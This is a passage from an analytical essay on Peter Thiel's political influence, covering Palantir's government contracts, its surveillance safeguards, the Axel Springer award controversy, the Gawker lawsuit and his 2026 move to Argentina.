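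Data sharing between agencies is harder to trace to a contract. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. In May the *New York Times* reported that at least four agencies had adopted Foundry, which could make it easier to merge their records. Palantir's board denies that the company is building a "master database" or supplying any project to unify federal databases. No public contract contradicts this. But a government can build a detailed picture of someone without a single database if each agency can load the others' files into its own system.

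### Do the safeguards work?

Thiel's original argument for Palantir was about civil liberties as well as terrorism. He told *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2011 that the attacks of 11 September had opened the way to abuses and draconian policies, and that another attack would do the same. He proposed giving investigators the best technology available, with controls to make them use it lawfully. These would limit each officer to the records needed for a task and log who had looked at what. He put more weight on lawful conduct here than in "The Straussian Moment", which he wrote a year after founding the company.

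Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who later worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that a government can switch the controls off. Palantir's own description of its product largely supports him. The customer sets the permissions, and its compliance staff read the logs. These controls can catch a police officer who looks up an ex-wife, but they are much weaker when the person misusing the system is in charge of it or when the agency's official policy is the problem.

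In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that a security team at the bank JPMorgan, a private customer, had misused Palantir's software to monitor colleagues' emails, browsing and phone locations, with little supervision, until senior executives learned that the team was watching them too.

Limits set by courts and lawmakers look more promising, because a police chief cannot switch them off. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down state rules that let police analyse linked data too freely, in a case that covered Hesse's use of Palantir software. The court still allowed such analysis but required lawmakers to specify when police may use it.

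Critics make the broader charge that Palantir enables mass surveillance. In their shareholder proposal, the nuns said that its technology lets authorities monitor people with "unprecedented precision", and that ICE uses it to combine social media activity with private data. The board replied that Palantir is neither a data company nor a surveillance company, that it does not collect or sell personal data, and that customers own what they put into the software.

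The main worry is the harm done when agencies combine people's records and use them for a new purpose, whoever owns the records. Someone who gives a health agency an address to get medical care has not agreed to help immigration officers find the house. Palantir is right that it differs from a data broker, which buys and sells people's details, but that does not answer this worry. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) adds that the detailed terms of such contracts rarely become public, so people cannot easily find out which of their records an agency has linked. The government bears most of the responsibility for these choices, but Palantir knowingly sells the tool that makes them practical.

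### The April 2026 statement

In April 2026 Palantir published 22 political propositions condensed from *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. The company argued that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their country a debt and should help defend it, that someone will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, and that national service should be a universal duty. In the most disputed points, it called some cultures dysfunctional and regressive and warned against an empty pluralism.

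Blundell (2026), in *Peter Thiel's "Palantir," The Company That Owns The Trump Regime*, called the statement terrifying and Palantir the most dangerous company in the world. In Britain, where the National Health Service uses Palantir's software, an opposition MP compared the statement to the ramblings of a supervillain. By that month, more than 200,000 people there had already signed petitions opposing Palantir, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*.

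Blundell's title gets the relationship backwards, since Palantir is a supplier that depends on the US government for 41 percent of its revenue. The statement is also poor evidence of what Thiel thinks. It came from a book by Karp, who gave money to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign, and its demand for universal national service conflicts sharply with libertarianism. It does not propose ending elections. Still, it is reasonable to worry when a company that ranks cultures also supplies the software used to choose whom to deport.

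### Does the software strengthen the executive?

It probably does. Scattered records have long limited what a president can do in practice, as have laws such as the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts sharing between agencies but has broad exceptions. Linked records make it easy to look up almost anyone. Courts and Congress have no equivalent tool for checking what the agencies do.

Nobody can say how many arrests Palantir's ImmigrationOS software made possible, because ICE also gained many new officers and detention places. In July 2025 Congress gave the agency about $75 billion in extra funding, some 2,500 times the value of the ImmigrationOS contract.

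Palantir also strengthens whoever holds office. It has worked with ICE since the Obama administration, and says negotiations for its latest contract with the agency began under Biden. Enforcing immigration law more efficiently does not make an elected government undemocratic. The danger is that agencies can now act faster than courts can review their actions. In November 2025, in a case that did not involve Palantir, a federal judge blocked the IRS from giving taxpayers' addresses to ICE, but the IRS had already handed over about 47,000.

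### Does Thiel direct its use?

There is no public evidence that Palantir gives Thiel power over government. Good evidence would be a message from Thiel about whom an agency should investigate, or a board decision he forced through to change how a customer used Palantir's product. Nothing like this has emerged in more than twenty years, despite several large leaks about Thiel and Palantir.

Thiel clearly makes money from the government's use of Palantir. He owns about 4 percent of the company, which was worth around $430 billion in November 2026, making his stake worth some $17 billion. He also has a large interest in Anduril, a weapons maker that paid Palantir $17.7 million in 2025 and in which Palantir invested $40 million.

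Palantir does have influence in Washington. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) describes how the company hired people who had worked at the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, and sharply increased its lobbying. Norris's *State Department Wants Palantir's Advice on Free Speech and "Countering Digital Surveillance"* (2026) reports that the department has sought the company's advice on both subjects. Thiel's friendship with Vance may help as well. All this could win Palantir contracts and get its views on policy heard, which is real power, but many military suppliers have it too.

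### Has anyone used it against voters, opponents or the press?

No documented case shows an agency using Palantir to remove people from voter rolls or to single out a party's supporters.

The evidence on political opponents is more worrying. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Analysts at an ICE division had compiled reports on protesters, taking many of the names from a private website. That division manages its cases in Palantir software, which may well have held some of these files, but the known evidence does not establish that the software helped to choose whom to target. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, reports that Palantir earlier researched protest prediction for the Army, and asks whether its tools now target dissent,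 which is a fair question given that research but one the research does not answer.

The closest case involving the press came to light in 2011, when leaked emails showed that Palantir staff had worked with two other security firms on a proposal to undermine WikiLeaks, partly by putting pressure on the journalist Glenn Greenwald. The intended customer was private, a law firm that wanted Bank of America as a client. Nobody is known to have carried out the proposal, and Karp apologised to Greenwald. More recently, Palantir sued the Swiss magazine *Republik* to make it print the company's replies to its reporting. A Zurich court rejected 22 of the 23 claims in June 2026, as Techdirt's *Palantir stories* recount. The lawsuit put legal pressure on a small magazine but did not involve Palantir's software.

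The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because much of the work is secret. When the board opposed the human rights assessment, it argued that confidentiality and classification laws would prevent Palantir from examining work such as its ICE contracts in the detail the assessment required. Government inspectors and congressional committees can get access that shareholders cannot. If they read the audit logs that Thiel once offered as protection against abuse, they could find out whether ICE searched for people because of their politics.

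## Why do critics see an anti-democratic project, and how do defenders answer?

People who call Thiel's politics an anti-democratic project may be accusing him of any of four things:

- He thinks democracy works badly.
- He wants to escape democratic rule.
- He is trying to weaken elections, courts or the press.
- He holds power that voters cannot check, whatever he wants to do with it.

These charges need different kinds of evidence. The 2009 essay is enough to establish Thiel's low opinion of democracy, but proving that he is trying to weaken elections would require evidence of something he did to weaken them. The charge that he has unchecked power doesn't depend on his motives, since a billionaire who loved democracy could have just as much. Critics often prove the opinion and then write as if they had proved the rest, while defenders often deny the hostile motive and ignore the power.

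### The critics

Jonathan Chait made the charge about weakening democracy in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (2016), a week before that year's election. He argued that economic libertarians have always feared that a majority would vote to take money from a minority, and that the American right increasingly doubted it could win majorities for its economic programme. He concluded that the Republican Party was moving towards pursuing libertarian ends by authoritarian means. His example was Thiel, who had despaired of voters in 2009 and then donated more than a million dollars to elect Trump.

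Nobody disputes Chait's facts about Thiel, but his inference that Thiel favors authoritarian means depends on his own view of Trump. Thiel said in a speech that same day that Trump's voters took him seriously but not literally. Trump was also an odd choice for anyone hoping to protect free markets from voters, since he attacked free trade and promised not to cut Social Security or Medicare.

Still, Chait judged Trump more accurately than Thiel did, since Trump tried to overturn his 2020 defeat. In 2022, Thiel gave additional money to support Masters after Masters had said in an advertisement that Trump won. That gift is the best evidence that Thiel has helped anyone undermine elections, though he may have backed Masters out of loyalty to a long-serving employee.

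Chafkin's biography, *The Contrarian* (2021), is mostly about power. Its most serious political claim concerns a 2019 White House dinner that Thiel, then a Facebook board member, had with Trump, Jared Kushner and Mark Zuckerberg. Chafkin reports that Thiel later told a confidant about an understanding reached at the dinner, under which Facebook would keep declining to fact-check politicians and the administration would go easy on regulation. Zuckerberg called the idea of a deal ridiculous. The claim depends on an unnamed person's memory of what Thiel said, so it is far from proven. But the dinner did take place, and it gave Thiel and Zuckerberg access to the president that few voters have.

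Cohen (2017), in *The Libertarian Logic of Peter Thiel*, draws on *Zero to One* to warn about unchecked power. Thiel argues in that book that a company without close competitors can afford to plan ahead, treat its workers well and take ethics seriously. Cohen concludes that monopoly profits would replace taxes, and technology executives would set priorities in place of elected officials. In the passages Cohen quotes, Thiel praises monopoly but does not propose replacing a government. Cohen's concern applies even without such a proposal, because people who cannot avoid using a company's service cannot vote out its chief executive.

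Cohen also recalls that Thiel responded to Edward Snowden's revelations about the National Security Agency by rejecting the comparison with Big Brother and saying the agency looked more like the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films. This reaction is strange for a libertarian, because if the problem with mass surveillance is incompetence, better software would fix it. Thiel chairs a company that sells such software.

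According to Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy*, published in October 2025, Thiel's investments in data mining and politics put into practice the belief he stated in a 2009 essay. This infers a motive from his investments, but someone who only wanted to make money could have made all the same ones. Thiel also invested early in Facebook, SpaceX and Airbnb. Palantir is a poor example too, since Thiel co-founded it six years before he wrote the essay.

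Gil Duran, a former press secretary to Democratic politicians, goes furthest among the critics. His book *The Nerd Reich* (2026) argues that a group of technology billionaires wants to replace democracy with corporate autocracy. In a Berlin speech, *Silicon Valley Fascism After the Midterms* (2026), he calls Thiel the group's spiritual father and says its members are "investing in" democracy's "demise".

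His best evidence is a 2010 talk in which Thiel called technology an "incredible alternative to politics". Explaining the idea behind PayPal, Thiel said that libertarians could never win an election on some issues, but that they might "unilaterally change the world" through technology without having to persuade anyone. Thiel had hinted at bypassing voters in this way in his 2009 essay.

Duran's other evidence is weaker. He cites a Bloomberg count of 16 Thiel associates in senior posts in the second Trump administration. The network is real, and a big change from 2016. But former employees have their own ambitions, and Duran offers no evidence that Thiel instructed any of them. He also calls Vance "entirely the creation" of Thiel, which leaves out Trump's endorsement and McConnell's money.

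He also notes that Yarvin wanted a chief executive to dismantle the federal government, and that Trump then put Elon Musk in charge of DOGE, a cost-cutting drive. A much simpler explanation is that Musk proposed such a body directly to Trump in August 2024 and spent more than $250 million on that year's elections, to which Thiel gave nothing.

The academics Harrison Smith and Roger Burrows give a more careful account in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (2021). They treat neoreaction as a group of plans for exit, in which small corporate states compete for residents as companies compete for customers. They count Urbit and seasteading among these plans and trace many of neoreaction's ideas to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book predicting that digital money would let rich people escape national taxes.

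Thiel wrote a preface to the book's 2020 edition, so he is clearly interested in its ideas. Smith and Burrows acknowledge that projects such as Urbit may never succeed, but think they are worth studying because they show what future their backers imagine. However, grouping Thiel with Yarvin hides the two men's disagreement about absolute rule.

### The defenders

Thiel presents himself as a defender of individual freedom. In the leaked lectures of September 2025, he described himself as a libertarian or classical liberal who differed from others of that kind only in worrying about the Antichrist. Politicians of every kind claim to love freedom, so this proves little by itself, but it does count against the idea that he wants a dictator, because he says he fears an all-powerful state most.

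Thiel's defenders can also point out that his 2009 essay proposed withdrawing from politics rather than ruling anyone. Even Chait describes the essay as turning to space colonies and private islands.

Critics reply that Thiel stayed in American politics. Seven years after the essay he campaigned for a presidential candidate, and he later backed two Senate candidates while chairing a major government contractor. This reply is decisive against the exit defence, because a plan to leave American politics cannot excuse what Thiel has done inside it.

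The same facts also support a different defence, that Thiel's political funding looks like ordinary participation in democracy. He had little hope for voting in 2009, yet he went on to fund candidates who had to win votes. Donors in both parties fund candidates, and voters remain free to reject them, as Arizona's voters rejected Masters. When Facebook employees objected in 2016 to having a Trump supporter on the board, Cohen quotes Zuckerberg as replying that caring about diversity means standing up for "the rights of people with different viewpoints".

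This defence covers Thiel's method but not his candidates' aims. A candidate can win a fair election and then ignore the courts, so it is fair to object to Thiel's funding of Vance, who advised that Trump should defy them. The defence also doesn't address unequal power, since a donor with $15 million can get a candidate a hearing that ordinary voters can't afford to get for theirs.

Many libertarians share Thiel's low opinion of voters but draw a different conclusion. The law professor Ilya Somin, in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), argues that most people know little about policy because one vote almost never decides an election, which gives them little reason to study the issues. People choosing where to live have more reason to inform themselves because their choice determines where they live. Somin would therefore shrink government and move power to states and towns, which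 compete for residents under a constitution that protects everyone's rights. He also helped bring a lawsuit against Trump's emergency tariffs, and federal courts ruled against the tariffs.

The Free State Project, founded by the political scientist Jason Sorens in 2001, asks libertarians to move to New Hampshire and campaign there. Its members have won seats in the state legislature. The project offers a kind of exit that leaves elections and courts in place, so someone can accept much of Thiel's diagnosis without giving up on democracy.

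### The Axel Springer Award

All these arguments came up in Berlin in September 2026, when the German publisher Axel Springer gave Thiel its annual award. The company owns Politico, Business Insider and the tabloid *Bild*, and earlier winners include Zuckerberg, Musk and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In *Axel Springer und die Techmilliardäre*, an article for the campaign group LobbyControl, Anhold (2026) notes that the publisher honoured Thiel partly for contributing to the "resilience of democracies" and finds this more than a little ironic.

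Döpfner had defended the choice before the ceremony. Knauth (2026), in *Auszeichnung*, reports that Döpfner called Thiel, who was born in Frankfurt, probably the most influential German of our time by a wide margin, and a particularly brave dissenter. Döpfner described Palantir as a "protective power of democracy" and said that democracy worldwide would be in much greater danger without such a company. The article's introduction applies the phrase to Thiel, but Döpfner used it only for the company.

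The claim about Palantir is half right. Ukraine's army uses its software against Russia, so the company does help defend a democracy from invasion. But that doesn't protect citizens from their own police and immigration officers, and the German dispute over Palantir is about police use of its software. Bavaria, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg have all chosen it for their police forces.

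More than 120 of the company's own staff, at Politico and Business Insider, wrote to Döpfner to object, according to Darcy (2026), in *Döpfner's Thiel Tribute*. On the night, organisers counted 400 people at a protest outside the building. Some dressed as the wizard Gandalf because Thiel names companies after things in Tolkien's books. Reuter (2026), in *Hunderte demonstrieren gegen Preisverleihung an Peter Thiel*, quotes a spokesman who accused Thiel of having nothing but contempt for democratic institutions. Other protesters objected to Palantir's part in surveillance and war. One person got onto the stage with a banner.

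The German journalists' union criticised the award because Thiel is a major backer of Trump, who had just shut several news organisations, including Politico, out of the White House. The objection blames Thiel for a decision by a president he helped to elect once, ten years earlier. It is a better criticism of Axel Springer, which hosted the ceremony and owns Politico. Grimberg (2026) observes in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen*, an account of the ceremony, that nobody there mentioned the exclusion.

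Döpfner mocked the protesters. He listed their insults and said the evening would probably have passed without protests if he had invited antisemites, Islamists or crime bosses. Thiel sounded more respectful of the city's voters. Many young Berliners had just voted for the socialist party Die Linke, and Thiel said people should take their reasons seriously.

Bari Weiss, the editor-in-chief of CBS News, gave the speech in Thiel's honour and was franker than Döpfner about the difficulty. She said that she and Thiel sometimes disagreed about the press, which she considers indispensable to liberal democracy. If they did disagree, she would count it as a win for her side that he accepted a prize from an institution that stands for press freedom. That is generous to Thiel, because he conceded nothing by accepting it, and Brussels Signal reported that he called much of the media a "left-wing hate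 factory" that same evening.

Axel Springer defended its award to Thiel on free-speech grounds. In its July announcement, quoted in TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award*, the company said that people had "attacked and vilified" Thiel for his views, and that a festival in Vienna had cancelled a discussion with him after protests. It told LobbyControl that an award does not mean agreement with the winner's politics. The free-speech argument holds for the Vienna cancellation, which stopped a debate, but it is weaker for the prize because objecting to an honour does not stop anyone from speaking.

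The dispute also involved money. In February 2025 the German business monthly *Manager Magazin* reported that Döpfner's son Moritz, formerly chief of staff at Thiel Capital, was raising a venture fund and that Thiel would invest $50 million. *Politico's $50M Peter Thiel Problem*, published in Duran's newsletter The Nerd Reich, quotes the report in translation. The fund's target of $75 million came from a filing with the US financial regulator, and the figure for Thiel's share came from several unnamed insiders. Both Thiel and the younger Döpfner declined to comment. The elder Döpfner had earlier told the *Washington Post* that he had met Thiel only a few times and was not close to him.

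If the figure is right, Thiel supplied two thirds of the fund's target, and Axel Springer honoured the main investor in its chief executive's son's fund. The company told LobbyControl that its editors alone decide what to publish, and some evidence supports this. Its journalists openly criticised the award, and Duran praised Business Insider for an unflinching article about Thiel, although he found Politico's coverage thin. The investment creates a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it changed any coverage.

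Beckedahl (2026), in *Absurd, aber logisch*, alleges that Döpfner and Thiel share an interest in strengthening Alternative for Germany. He cites *Careless People* (2025), a memoir by the former Facebook lobbyist Sarah Wynn-Williams. By his account, the book describes a board meeting in which Thiel apparently argued that Facebook should support far-right parties in the European Union, partly through its algorithms, to get friendlier regulation.

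Secretly adjusting a platform to favour certain parties would be an attack on fair elections. But the evidence here is a second-hand account of one person's recollection of a proposal, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, has said the book contains false accusations about its executives. Beckedahl says people must assume Meta makes such adjustments until someone proves otherwise, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on Meta. Thiel also publicly criticised the party that same month.

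### The lawsuit that closed Gawker

The Gawker case is a much better test of whether Thiel has attacked the press, because nobody disputes what he did. In 2007 a Gawker Media blog disclosed that he was gay. Five years later Gawker published part of a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who sued for invasion of privacy. Thiel secretly paid for the lawsuit. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker Media filed for bankruptcy in June. Its flagship site closed that August, and Hogan later settled for $31 million.

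The public learned of Thiel's role only in May 2016, after the verdict. He told the *New York Times* that he had spent about $10 million on lawsuits against Gawker, and that this was "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence". He said Gawker had bullied people even when it did not serve the public interest, and that he did not think most journalists behaved that way. He called the effort one of his greater philanthropic acts. He had also given money to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

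Much of this justification holds up. Hogan had a strong claim, since few people would accept a website publishing a secretly filmed recording of them having sex. Press freedom has limits, and a jury heard the evidence in open court. Thiel used the courts in this case without weakening them, and campaign groups also often pay for other people's lawsuits.

The secrecy and the aim are harder to defend. Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered, which makes more sense if the goal was to make Gawker itself pay than if they only wanted to get him paid. Gawker could not properly weigh a settlement because it did not know that a billionaire was funding its opponent. The case also ended a publication whose other journalism had no connection with Hogan.

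Thiel deliberately used his wealth to help destroy a news organisation, Gawker, by funding Hulk Hogan's lawsuit over a sex tape. This was one outlet, ten years ago, and no similar case has come to light since. But an editor considering a story about any very rich person now has to ask who might quietly pay for a lawsuit, and defending even an accurate story can be ruinously expensive. A privacy ruling limited to the tape would have protected Hogan without creating that fear.

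### Does the move to Argentina count as exit?

In 2026 Thiel moved with his family to Buenos Aires, where he bought a mansion and met President Javier Milei, a libertarian economist. *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the move to Argentina's plan to attract rich investors with citizenship. It was soon unclear how much time he spent there. According to *Peter Thiel's broken doorbell* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026), reporters watched the house for days in June, amid rumours that he was already leaving, and found it empty.

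The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Flees to Argentina* links Thiel's move to Argentina with a warning by Yarvin that Trump's Silicon Valley supporters should prepare to flee in case the Democrats returned to power. Duran writes that Thiel "appears to be heeding" this advice. The only evidence is that Yarvin gave the advice and Thiel, his friend, later did something similar. Thiel hardly needed the suggestion, since he had become a citizen of New Zealand in 2011.

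New Lines Magazine's *What Is Peter Thiel up to in Argentina?* attributes Thiel's move to Argentina to a vision of political and economic control more than to taxes or paranoia. González and Leclercq (2026), in *Os rastros de Peter Thiel na Argentina*, look for the explanation in a network of politicians, businesspeople and economic interests. Good connections in Buenos Aires could help Thiel's businesses, but influence over a friendly government is nearly the opposite of exit, so these critics' charge is about power.

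Tax is the popular explanation for Thiel's move, because campaigners in California had proposed a 5 percent tax on billionaires' assets. The Spectator objects that he could have lowered his tax bill by moving to Miami, where he already owned property, and suggests that he is drawn to unusual experiments. Two other facts count against the tax explanation. The Californian proposal applied to people living in the state on 1 January 2026, months before the move, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

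The Spectator's reading fits best with what Thiel has said since 2009, and Milei's free-market programme is an experiment he would naturally want to watch. But the move is a very limited form of exit. Thiel still chairs Palantir and can still fund American candidates, so he has kept his influence over the United States even though he can now avoid daily life there. He hasn't escaped democracy either, because Argentines elected Milei and can vote him out in October 2027.
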